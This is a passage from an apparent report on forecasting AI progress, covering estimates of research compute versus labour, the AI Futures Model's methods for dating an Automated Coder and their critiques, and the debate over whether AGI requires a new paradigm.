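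They then changed one assumption, replacing raw computing power with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford. Researchers who want to improve the largest models may need experiments close to the size of those models, and the models keep growing. Although each chip had become cheaper, the cost of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. In this version, labour and experiments are close to strict complements, and the explosion does not happen.

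Neither estimate is firm. The staff figures come from the data company PitchBook and do not separate researchers from salespeople. Whitfill and Wu gathered many of the wages from job advertisements and sites such as Glassdoor. The weakest input is research compute, which they set at one-third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This especially weakens the second estimate, because the regression is supposed to show how companies trade off near-frontier experiments against people, but the assumption keeps the number of those experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that the result could be badly wrong for this reason.

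The ratio is also doubtful. Denain and Wu, writing for Epoch AI after the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai listed their shares, describe the final training run as the last step in a long and expensive exploration. Companies also spend computing power on experiments of various sizes, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release, so developing a model costs much more than its final run.

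The data also end before AI systems did much research. They show how companies substituted between people and chips, but forecasters need to know whether hundreds of thousands of AI copies could make progress with few experiments. That probably depends on how well researchers can extrapolate from small tests. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing power of one full-size test. Whitfill and Wu treat this skill as fixed. AI researchers who were better at it than people would make computing power less of a bottleneck, while methods that only work well at scale, like those in Davidson's example, would make it more of one. More efficient algorithms do not help here, because they make the frontier model and the experiments on it more powerful in the same proportion.

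A company can also buy more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula and notes that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. He calculates that, once this extra compute is counted, AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent speed-up. The fixed-compute rows in the tables therefore correctly estimate the progress from labour alone but underestimate what a rich company would achieve.

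Besides experiments, progress could be limited by human labour (if AI can help with only some parts of research), chips for running the AI researchers, chips for training, or data, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). Any of these could weaken the link from better AI to better algorithms. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) focuses on human labour. In its model, research consists of tasks that cannot easily replace one another, and better technology both makes AI labour cheaper and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI labour does little to help with tasks that AI cannot yet perform, so running more copies of an AI has a different effect from making each copy more capable. The model leaves out experiment compute, so it cannot settle the dispute over σ.

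### Where recent gains came from

How much researchers can achieve without more chips also depends on how much of past progress came from algorithms in the first place. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated this from 1,324 test scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They placed all the models on one scale of capability, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that a model's capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of its training compute, plus a term for the quality of its algorithms:

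C = k × log(training compute) + b

Estimating k required models that differed in size but used the same recipe. Three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models each, met this requirement, and the average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The estimate is very uncertain. Taken separately, the three Llama generations give factors of 5, 4 and 20 a year, and the full range is 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues do not know why the figure for Llama 3.1 is so high and are more suspicious of it, but they saw no strong reason to exclude it. Lacking data to test it, they also assume that algorithms help equally at every scale, an assumption that Davidson's argument calls into question.

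The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. Algorithms alone would have supplied roughly 0.3 of that, a little over half, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. Greenblatt's figure of two-thirds is above the central estimate but well within the range.

Later evidence suggests that algorithms' share of progress is higher. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in December that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and public estimates of their computing power had typically been too high. If outsiders overestimate the computing power behind a recent model, Ho and colleagues' method attributes too much of its capability to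 chips and too little to algorithms.

Kaplan also compared models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a network predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports some of his figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses, but their scores on Anthropic's capability index rose from 130 to 133 to 140. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also had nearly equal losses but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137.

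These comparisons show how much companies gained from what they did after pretraining. They do not cleanly separate the gains from algorithms from the gains from computing power, because companies have also used more chips for reinforcement learning. The figure of 10^26 operations is better evidence for Kaplan's claim.

If he is right, researchers have more influence over the pace than the usual split between algorithms and compute suggests. Doubling the rate of algorithmic improvement while training compute grows as before would make overall progress about 1.5 times as fast if algorithms account for 54% of it, as in Ho and colleagues' central estimate, and 1.9 times as fast if they account for 90%. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made a similar point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said progress could accelerate even without much larger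 training runs as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms.

But a company that trains its best models with less computing power has more left for the experiments that make such savings possible, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Anthropic's modest training runs are therefore weak evidence that its researchers, human or AI, could have found the same algorithms with fewer experiments. A forecast of what automated researchers would do on a fixed stock of chips still depends on σ, and the only direct estimates of it are 2.58 and approximately zero.

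## Estimating the distance to full automation of coding

The idea production function describes how fast AI improves, but forecasting a date also requires an estimate of how far AI must improve. The AI Futures Project measures that distance in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company's training runs grow 2.6-fold in a year while its algorithms become five times as efficient, its effective compute grows 13-fold. The group's AI Futures Model, released in December 2025 and revised in April and August 2026, estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder (AC) would need, then simulates how long a leading company would take to get there.

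Forecasters used to base their estimates of what AGI would require on the human brain. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train something like a brain, allowed for better algorithms, and got a median date of 2050. Tom Davidson's later model kept the brain comparison, added the speed-up from AI that does part of the research, and gave 2040. The new model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), instead uses trends in what AI systems can already do. Its developers now consider these trends better evidence than the brain.

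### How the simulation works

In a simulation, effective compute determines the share of coding tasks AI can do. The share follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105% by default. The ceiling is above 100% only so that AI can do every task once effective compute reaches some finite amount. People and AI then divide the tasks as efficiently as possible. One task can barely substitute for another, so a few slow ones hold up the rest.

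The resulting coding labour, after a discount for duplicated effort, combines with experiment compute to determine how many experiments the company runs. Thomas Kwa of METR reports in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) that the median setting makes labour and compute slight complements. In the last section's terms, σ is about 0.87, close to the Cobb-Douglas case. Research taste then multiplies what the company learns from each experiment. This learning makes algorithms more efficient, but the same amount of it yields smaller gains as ideas get harder to find. Better algorithms and a growing stock of chips raise effective compute, which lets AI do more of the coding, and the loop repeats.

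Data support only some of the model's settings, and its makers describe the rest as intuitive guesses. They therefore run the simulation many times, drawing the settings from a range each time, to produce a distribution of dates.

After AC, extra coding labour helps less and less because a shortage of chips limits experiments. The pace then depends on how quickly AI gains research taste. After the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) milestone, some simulation runs reach artificial superintelligence (ASI) within months, and others slow down until the company gets more chips. An AI counts as ASI in the model when, in virtually every cognitive task, its lead over the best people is twice their lead over the median professional.

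The fast runs usually need taste to improve quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Taste doesn't improve that quickly in the December version's median case, where each doubling of the research speed-up would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved. The doublings got shorter in 38% of the simulations. The August version also simulates the training of new models, since a better algorithm doesn't improve a company's AI until the company trains a model with it. This made the period after AC somewhat longer.

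### The original model and titotal's critique

The model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 was cruder. It forecast a superhuman coder, a somewhat more demanding milestone than AC. Eli Lifland told AXRP that he and his colleagues did the modeling late and that it mainly explained the reasoning already in the story, partly because moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting. Flaws in the model therefore weaken the story less than one might expect, but the model also gave the story less support than its graphs suggested.

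In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. Its main target was the assumed growth of the 80% time horizon. The simpler of the project's two methods started at 15 minutes, with a first doubling that took 4.5 months. In the case to which the forecasters gave roughly 40% of the weight, each later doubling took 10% less time than the one before. These times add up to a finite total:

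4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

After 45 months the horizon is infinite, even if it started at a nanosecond. The AI Futures Project replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* that a forecaster who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easily the horizon doubles depends on how capable the AI already is. That answers the nanosecond objection, but it makes the date depend on how far along the curve present models are, which the data could hardly show. METR's graph had eleven points, and titotal fitted two curves to them almost equally well. By 2030 the horizon was infinite on one curve and a few months on the other.

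titotal also ran the model backwards. It implied that AI research in 2022 had gone at about 0.6 times its normal speed for lack of AI help, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. The cause was a bug. The model began with AI speeding research up 1.1-fold and ended, at the superhuman coder, with 8.5-fold. Halfway between, the code took the geometric mean of 1.1 and 8.5, which is 3.06. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of the gains above 1, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives 1.87. He thought that going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% one was about as hard as going from 100% to 200%. The same idea, that the gain above 1 is the thing that doubles, later became the basis of the uplift method.

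Fixing this bug alone moved the forecast nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. The project paid each critic $500. It also admitted that a widely shared graph of *AI 2027*'s forecast had not come from the model and contained a separate bug. On the more elaborate method, titotal had shown that the calculation never used the curve fitted to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The project said the curve had informed its forecasters' guesses, but largely agreed that this part of the method was pointless and left it out of the new model.

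The December 2025 model moved the date for a superhuman coder much further, from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median settings and accelerating time horizons. About two of the five years came from a smaller predicted boost from AI before that milestone. The old model had assumed that AI which doubled researchers' output would permanently double the growth rate of software efficiency, with no allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Slower growth in chips and staff added about a year, counting experiment compute added another, and revised estimates, mostly of how time horizons grow, added the last. Most of the change came from corrected equations, with little from new evidence about AI, and the model could still contain another mistake of that size.

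### Setting the requirement by time horizon

One of the model's inputs is the effective compute required for an AC, which the December version estimated from METR's time horizon measurements. It extrapolated the relation between effective compute and the 80% time horizon until the horizon reached the length the forecaster thinks an AC needs.

Forecasters disagree widely about that length. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo estimated one year, having lowered his figure from three because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Lifland's estimate was 125 years. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that the gap came partly from how reliable each of them thinks an AC must be, and partly from how they count the length of a job that many people do in parallel.

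Going from one year to 125 takes seven doublings. At Lifland's 4.5 months each, they would take 31 months. In the model, the change moved Kokotajlo's date by only 14 months, from October 2028 to December 2029. The doublings go faster because AI is speeding up the research by then, and because the model assumes each one needs less additional effective compute than the last.

Forecasters call this second assumption superexponential growth, and the date depends heavily on it. The argument for it is that METR defines the horizon by how long a task takes people, so an AI that was better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If it reached that point with a finite amount of effective compute, the doublings must have got easier on the way. Lifland adds that long projects depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between projects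 better than specialised knowledge does. He expects the effect to become substantial for tasks of weeks to months.

On a graph of the quality of work on a task against the time spent, an AI's line starts higher than a person's because the AI knows more, but the person's line is steeper. The lines cross at the AI's time horizon. As AI improves, its line gets steeper and the crossing moves to the right. Once the AI's line is as steep as the person's, the lines never cross.

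A physicist who commented on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that an infinite horizon is incoherent for any finite machine, and that performance levels off when people or AIs get more time. An 80% horizon of about ten years would already exceed what a software engineer does in a career, so the trend could stay exponential and still pass human ability. Kokotajlo replied that curved trend lines give the same qualitative result as straight ones, but granted that it was also reasonable to keep an exponential trend and set a lower requirement for AC.

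With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, an exponential trend put AC in 2034, five years later than a superexponential one. Kwa calculates that changing the parameter that controls the trend's shape can move the date from 2028 to 2049. The AI Futures Project lists this parameter among the method's "huge weaknesses", along with doubt about whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC.

### Setting it by coding uplift

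Since August 2026, the project has given most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. This measure has a more natural threshold for full automation. If AI does 95% of the coding in negligible time and people do the remaining 5%, they get 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 times as much done. At about that point, AI working alone might match the human staff, because its strength at most of the work could make up for its slowness at the rest.

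The project's simplified version of the method assumes that the gain from AI, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

uplift − 1 = (present uplift − 1) × 2^(months ÷ doubling time)

months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. The gain (uplift minus 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AC would arrive in May 2028. On this path, engineers would be three times as fast as without AI in January 2027, five times in June, nine times in November and 17 times in April 2028. More than half of the final gain would come in the last six months.

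Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings needed | Months | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 4.2 | 42 | February 2030 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 2.7 | 13 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 8.9 | 44 | spring 2030 |
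| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | 25 | September 2028 |

The uplift required at AC hardly affects the forecast. The full model implies an uplift of 32, and using that figure adds less than four months. The doubling time matters much more, because the whole wait is proportional to it. Present uplift matters most when it is close to 1. Raising it from 2 to 4 shortens the wait by eight months, while lowering it from 2 to 1.04 lengthens the wait by 23 months.

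Kokotajlo treats an uplift of 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. The figure comes from a METR study that METR thinks underestimated the effect. But somebody who believes it should not also adopt the five-month doubling time, because that comes largely from surveys that would then be badly wrong. Employees at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 1.25 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an average of 4 with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings of about two months each. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's usual pace of improvement, and correcting for that gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised it to five, partly out of respect for Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that uplift grows more slowly.

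If employees exaggerate the gain by the same proportion every time, the estimated doubling time is right but the estimate of present uplift is too high. But the earlier survey's figure was the median for a group chosen for heavy use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whereas the later survey's was a geometric mean. Two such points are weak evidence for the doubling time, which is the input that affects the forecast date most. In December 2025 Kokotajlo had wished for a good uplift study every six months over several years, which would have given him a trend to extrapolate.

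The full model uses the same two facts, present uplift and its growth rate, to set the curve of automated tasks, and then calculates where on that curve the definition of AC is met. In the model, uplift's doubling time shrinks as AC approaches, and the growth of chips and staff can change. The project concedes that time horizon is easier to measure than uplift. It expects uplift to grow somewhat superexponentially too, but this affects the date far less than superexponential growth in time horizon does.

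### Setting it by revenue

AI companies' revenue can at least be measured. In December 2025 the project considered extrapolating it until AI made up most of the world economy. Starting from about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, revenue would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031. The August method uses a nearer target, which is each forecaster's guess of the leading AI developer's annual revenue when it has just achieved AC.

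The method extrapolates revenue as a function of capability. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), or about 17% per point. The index stood at 161 in August 2026 and was rising by 15 points a year, so revenue should grow tenfold a year if nothing changes. Anthropic's revenue had grown at that rate for several years. Because the method links revenue to capability, it forecasts slower revenue growth if data-centre construction slows, and faster growth if AI accelerates research.

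The forecasters expect revenue growth to fall soon, and their median for the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. At that rate, if they set the revenue level for AC ten times too low or too high, the forecast date moves by 14 to 17 months. Such an error would be easy to make, since nobody has seen a company with an AC. They also acknowledge that the fit leaves out other causes of revenue growth, such as profit margins and the share of chips that serve customers. A company could earn more by moving chips from research to serving customers, which would probably delay AC.

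### What the forecasters add by judgement

All three forecasters adjust the model's dates before publishing their own. Lifland's largest adjustment allows for undiscovered mistakes in the model. The old model, with his settings, gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, but he published 2030 on instinct, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He also adds time because the model assumes that training data improve in step with algorithms, which may not hold where companies cannot produce good enough data themselves. In December 2025, his adjustments, mainly these two, moved his median for AC from late 2030 to mid-2032. This shift is three times as large as the effect of switching between the five-month and 3.5-month doubling times above.

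In December, Kokotajlo set all his dates a year later than the model's, out of caution. In August, he set his date for AC one month earlier than the model's, because events seemed to be moving about 75% as fast as in *AI 2027*. That pace would bring AC in mid-2027, while a 60% pace would bring it in early 2028.

Brendan Halstead, who joined them as a forecaster in August, thought the model's forecast was overconfident. He lowered the probability of an AC by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. He had reasons to expect an AC sooner, including early results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks with checkable answers. But he also thought that an AI's judgement and trustworthiness might improve more slowly than its technical skill, which would slow the growth of uplift.

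The model also omits hardware research. AI could speed up the design and production of chips, and automate other parts of the economy that supply chipmakers. This mostly affects the time after AC. In December, Lifland raised the chance of getting from AC to ASI within three years from the model's 43% to 60%, mainly for this reason. Halstead limited the time from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in each simulation to two, five or ten years, or left it unlimited, with equal probability. He also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum of six months, to allow for unknown serial bottlenecks, which are steps that have to happen one after another however many copies of the AI are running. Training new models is one such step, and the project didn't account for the time it takes until August.

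### Whether agreement among the methods counts as confirmation

All three methods gave similar dates for AC. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the inputs without working out the results, and it made him slightly more confident. The AI Futures Project admits that its forecasters may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views, and that Lifland had seen the simplified uplift model's results before choosing his inputs for that method.

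The agreement between the three methods is weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts would be. The methods differ only in how they set the requirement. They then use the same simulation, with the same forecasts of chips and staff and the same assumption about how quickly ideas get harder to find. If fewer chips are available than forecast, all three dates move later. The trends also have a common cause, because coding agents that can handle longer tasks save engineers more time and sell better. The same few people chose what counts as AC in each case, after they had already published dates for it.

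Rejecting infinite time horizons is no longer enough reason to dismiss the forecast, because the uplift and revenue methods give similar results without assuming such horizons.

Kwa's model is a better test, because he works at another organisation and left out time horizons. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa deliberately assumed that AI never quite automates all of AI research and that tasks cannot substitute for one another. The model's median date for 99% automation of AI research is in 2032.

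That is four years later than May 2028, mainly because Kwa assumes slower growth in uplift and sets a higher threshold for automation. The two calculations are otherwise similar. In Kwa's model, uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), where f is the automated share of the work. Since f follows a standard S-curve, uplift minus 1 grows exponentially as long as effective compute does, just as in Kokotajlo's formula. Kwa assumes that effective compute is growing 13-fold a year in January 2026. At that rate, the middle of his range for how quickly capability turns into automation makes uplift minus 1 double about every nine months, and the whole range gives five to fourteen months. Putting nine months into Kokotajlo's formula moves AC from May 2028 to late 2029. Also requiring 99% automation, which means an uplift of 100, moves it to the second half of 2031.

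His inputs are not fully independent either, since he describes them as educated guesses taken from other models of this kind and from asking around. He suspects that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down or progress stalls, for example because chips and staff grow more slowly after 2030 and companies find nothing new worth spending on. Forecasters who think language models lack something essential expect roughly that kind of stall. Horizons, uplift and revenue could all keep rising on schedule until it happened, so extending their trends cannot show whether it is coming.

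## Whether AGI needs a new paradigm

All three methods in the last section extend trends in language models. Many researchers expect those trends to stop short of AGI, because they think the models lack something that further engineering cannot add. Some conclude that AGI must be decades away, since somebody has to invent a new paradigm first. Whether that follows depends on how big a change they mean, and people use "new paradigm" for anything from an extra stage of training to a replacement for neural networks.

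### Where engineering ends

A paradigm is the basic recipe for building and training a class of AI systems. The 2026 recipe for a language model is roughly to take a transformer network, train it to predict text, train it further by reinforcement learning, and freeze its weights before release. Engineering means scaling up these steps or making them more efficient, and writing better software around the finished model. A new paradigm replaces a step with something that more spending on the old recipe would never have produced.

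The transformer fits this definition well. Google researchers published this network design in 2017. It lets each word draw directly on every earlier word in the text, whereas older language models passed along a running summary, one word at a time. The goal of predicting text stayed the same, but spending more on the old networks would not have turned them into transformers.

Training on human feedback is harder to classify. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. This turned text predictors into chatbots in 2022, but it added a step to the training process without replacing any, as did reinforcement learning on written-out reasoning in 2024.

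An agent loop feeds a model the results of its own actions until it finishes the task. It counts as engineering because it changes nothing inside the network. Memory that persists between sessions can be engineering too, since a model can keep notes in files. *Prosaic Continual Learning* treats these notes as equivalent to the summaries a model writes when its context window, the text it can take in at once, fills up. Models differ in how well they use notes. Claude ignored an irrelevant note about an apple, while Kimi K2.5 always mentioned it. The post predicts that newer models will keep getting better at using notes, especially if companies train them for it.

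Continual learning, meaning that a system keeps learning from experience after its release, might require a new paradigm or only more engineering. A company could collect a month of an agent's work and run its usual training on it, which would be engineering. If that fails and the company needs a new algorithm to update the weights while the model is working, the model would no longer be frozen after release, and that would be a new paradigm. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that methods that change the weights may be closer than people assume. In February 2026, Sakana AI published a method somewhere between the two, in which a second network reads a document and immediately produces a small patch for the language model's weights.

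Whether a change counts as a new paradigm matters less to forecasters than whether existing trends continue through it. One reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, the essay in which Steven Byrnes predicts a different kind of AI, argues that they would probably continue fairly smoothly, because a new paradigm would first appear in a weak form and developers might combine it with language models. Another reply predicts that AGI will look like "some extra stuff stapled to an LLM". Someone who holds either view can accept that AGI needs a new paradigm and still extrapolate from today's models.

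### Four claims about what is enough

"Scaling won't get us to AGI" can be a denial of any of four claims, which allow developers to change very different things.

| Claim | What developers may still change |
|---|---|
| Bigger models of the same design suffice | Only the scale: network size, data and computing power |
| The language-model objective suffices | The design of the network, as long as it learns by predicting text |
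| The transformer suffices | The data and the training objective, for example video or experience in the physical world |
| Deep learning suffices | Almost anything, as long as the system is a many-layered network that learns by adjusting its weights |

If bigger models of the same design are enough for AGI, the other three claims are also true. But the other three could still be true if that claim is false, and the companies have in practice already abandoned it, since they have kept adding new kinds of training.

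The best-known critics object to different parts of the current approach. Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, objects mainly to learning by predicting text. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), trains a network to predict an abstract summary of what comes next rather than the individual words or pixels. Meta's V-JEPA 2, a model of this kind, still uses transformers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further and expects AGI to combine deep learning with something else.

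Byrnes doubts that language models would reach AGI even with far more reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. In 2026 he wrote that the term "language model" now includes such training. He thinks LeCun, Marcus and most other well-known sceptics share his doubt. His position is bolder than the common complaint that predicting the next word is not enough, because nobody builds leading models by next-word prediction alone any more.

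### From "not language models" to "not soon"

The argument that AGI is far off because language models cannot become AGI has four premises:

- Language models lack an ability that AGI requires.
- Engineering within the current recipe will not supply it, so AGI needs a new paradigm.
- Finding the new paradigm will take decades.
- AI developed before then will not speed up the search much.

Most of the public dispute concerns the first two premises. If sceptics are right about both, that shows only that something must be discovered. The date of AGI depends on the other two premises, which sceptics defend much less often.

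Thane Ruthenis defended the first two in detail in *A Bear Case*, posted to the forum LessWrong in March 2025. He expected models to keep improving, but in ways that had less and less to do with becoming generally smarter. He argued that a language model can be very good at one task and bad at another that looks almost the same, even where any person who could do one could do the other. His explanation was that models can handle problems whose solutions are in the training data, and problems very similar to those, but not the rest. He thought reinforcement learning would add reliable skills wherever a program can check the answer, but would hardly generalise beyond that.

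Ruthenis expected that longer chains of reasoning would not lead to maths being "solved", and that reports of AI innovating on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. A single proof doesn't mean maths is solved, but this one is far beyond what he expected. Ruthenis had also written that if maths were solved, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions.

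Sceptics who think language models lack some necessary ability can reasonably reply that mathematics is the most favourable case, because a proof is either right or wrong, and that inventing a field such as probability theory takes a different skill from answering a question somebody has already posed. But the list of tasks that supposedly require the missing ability has become shorter since March 2025, and the sceptics' claim becomes hard to test if they narrow it whenever a model succeeds.

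Byrnes has a more specific argument that something is missing. The main point of his *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, published in March 2026, is that a network with frozen weights cannot learn, by imitating people, to do what people do when their brains change. In his thought experiment, a company trains a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then gives the model a shelf of linear algebra textbooks to read. Byrnes predicts that it could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

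His reason is that the model rereads everything each time it writes a word, and can do only as many successive steps of processing per word as the network has layers. The later concepts in a textbook make no sense without the earlier ones. Somebody new to matrices needs weeks to learn these concepts in order, and her brain changes as she does so, whereas the model has to work through all of them again for every word. In his view, writing notes to itself would not help, because notes on linear algebra are as unintelligible to the model as the textbook.

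Commenters on *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* disagreed about this last step. One argued that a model's own words carry the results of its deepest layers back to its first layer, so the steps add up over a long chain of reasoning. Reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can absorb quickly. Another was fairly convinced by Byrnes and thought that fitting a person's long sequence of changes into a handful of layers would be extremely inefficient. When Byrnes wrote, nobody had run the experiment. It would be expensive, but a company could run it, and forecasters would learn more about the second premise from the result than from most benchmarks.

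Byrnes asks readers not to conclude from this post that language models cannot scale to superintelligence. He believes they cannot, but he has never published a full case for it and does not plan to. He expects a different kind of AI instead, which he calls "brain-like AGI".

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, did as much as anyone to persuade the field that larger networks would work. He left OpenAI in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). In a November 2025 interview, quoted in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* from the AI news site Transformer, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, after which it is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". According to 凤凰网's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), he thinks that more data and computing power will still bring progress but not leaps like those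 of the previous decade, and that present models generalise far worse than people do.

He has said little since. Sutskever stayed silent in August 2026 when rumours spread that SSI was about to release a model that updates its weights during use, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). His interview supports the view that research matters again. It gives much less support to the claim that AGI is far away, and he has raised billions of dollars to build superintelligence.

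LeCun has been far more outspoken. He left Meta in 2025 and founded AMI Labs to build world models, systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can predict the consequences of an action. At a conference in July 2026, he explained that decision and again described language models as a dead end (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). In October, he said that predicting the next word works well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most real-world information is much less predictable (The Korea Times, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, 2026).

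He also argues from amounts of data, as described in Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A typical language model trains on about 20 trillion tokens (fragments of text) of about three bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, taking in about two megabytes a second through the eyes.

20 trillion × 3 bytes = 60 terabytes

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

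A small child has therefore received about as much data as the model, or more, nearly all of it about the physical world. The comparison is a good argument against relying on text alone, but a weak one against transformers or deep learning, because developers can train both on video. It also overstates how much information a child gets from vision, because each moment looks almost identical to the last and most of the 115 terabytes are repetition.

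LeCun's concession about code and mathematics matters more for timelines than his doubts about robots, because the milestones in the previous sections concern coding, AI research and remote jobs. A system could qualify as an Automated Coder without being able to do physical tasks such as clearing a table, so the forecasts for coding could hold even if he is right about the physical world.

### How small the missing pieces might be

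People who doubt that AGI needs a new paradigm often grant that fully automating AI research may well take a component that current systems lack. They argue that finding it need not be a bigger breakthrough than putting a language model in an agent loop, which required no new theory of intelligence. Early agents worked badly, then improved as the models did.

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave an especially strong version of this view in November 2026, after the Riemann proof. He said the remaining gaps are "no longer intelligence" but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" (quoted in Raj 2026, *Superintelligence is arriving*). Meta is one of the companies that would benefit if this were true. Wang's reasoning is also open to the objection LeCun would make, since it treats the hardest problem in mathematics as the hardest problem in general.

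Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said there was evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", and that Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. But Sutskever called it a serious gap.

Past cases offer some support for the "small pieces" view. Reasoning, agent loops and training on human feedback each fixed a weakness that critics had called fundamental, and none required replacing the existing network. But this list includes only fixes that worked. Companies also try the easiest fixes first, so the remaining weaknesses should on average be harder to fix.

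Surveys tend to support the sceptics. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's main scholarly societies, published the best-known one in March 2025. Of its 475 respondents, about two-thirds of whom worked at universities, 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

The question was about scaling up current approaches, though people often cite the result as three-quarters of experts thinking that language models will not lead to AGI. Respondents had to decide for themselves what scaling up current approaches included, so someone who expected AGI in five years, through one more addition as large as reasoning training, could honestly have answered "unlikely". The question also did not cover when AGI would come. The answers predate nearly all of the progress that this report's later forecasts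 rely on, including the long-running agents of 2026.

The people who worry most about AI seem to think differently. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guesses, without survey data, that more than 95% of those who work on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth path to superintelligence. He adds that many of them, if asked directly, would say that important changes of method are possible, but would answer every other question as if none were coming. If he is right, the two groups may differ more in how they forecast than in how they would answer a question like the society's.

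### How long a new paradigm might take

Scott Alexander's reply to sceptics, *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), accepts that language models may never become AGI but argues that this doesn't mean AGI is far off. He asks which landmark in the history of AI is the last one that language models and AGI will share. His landmarks are neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. If the transformer was the wrong turn, the field has to find another advance about as big as the transformer.

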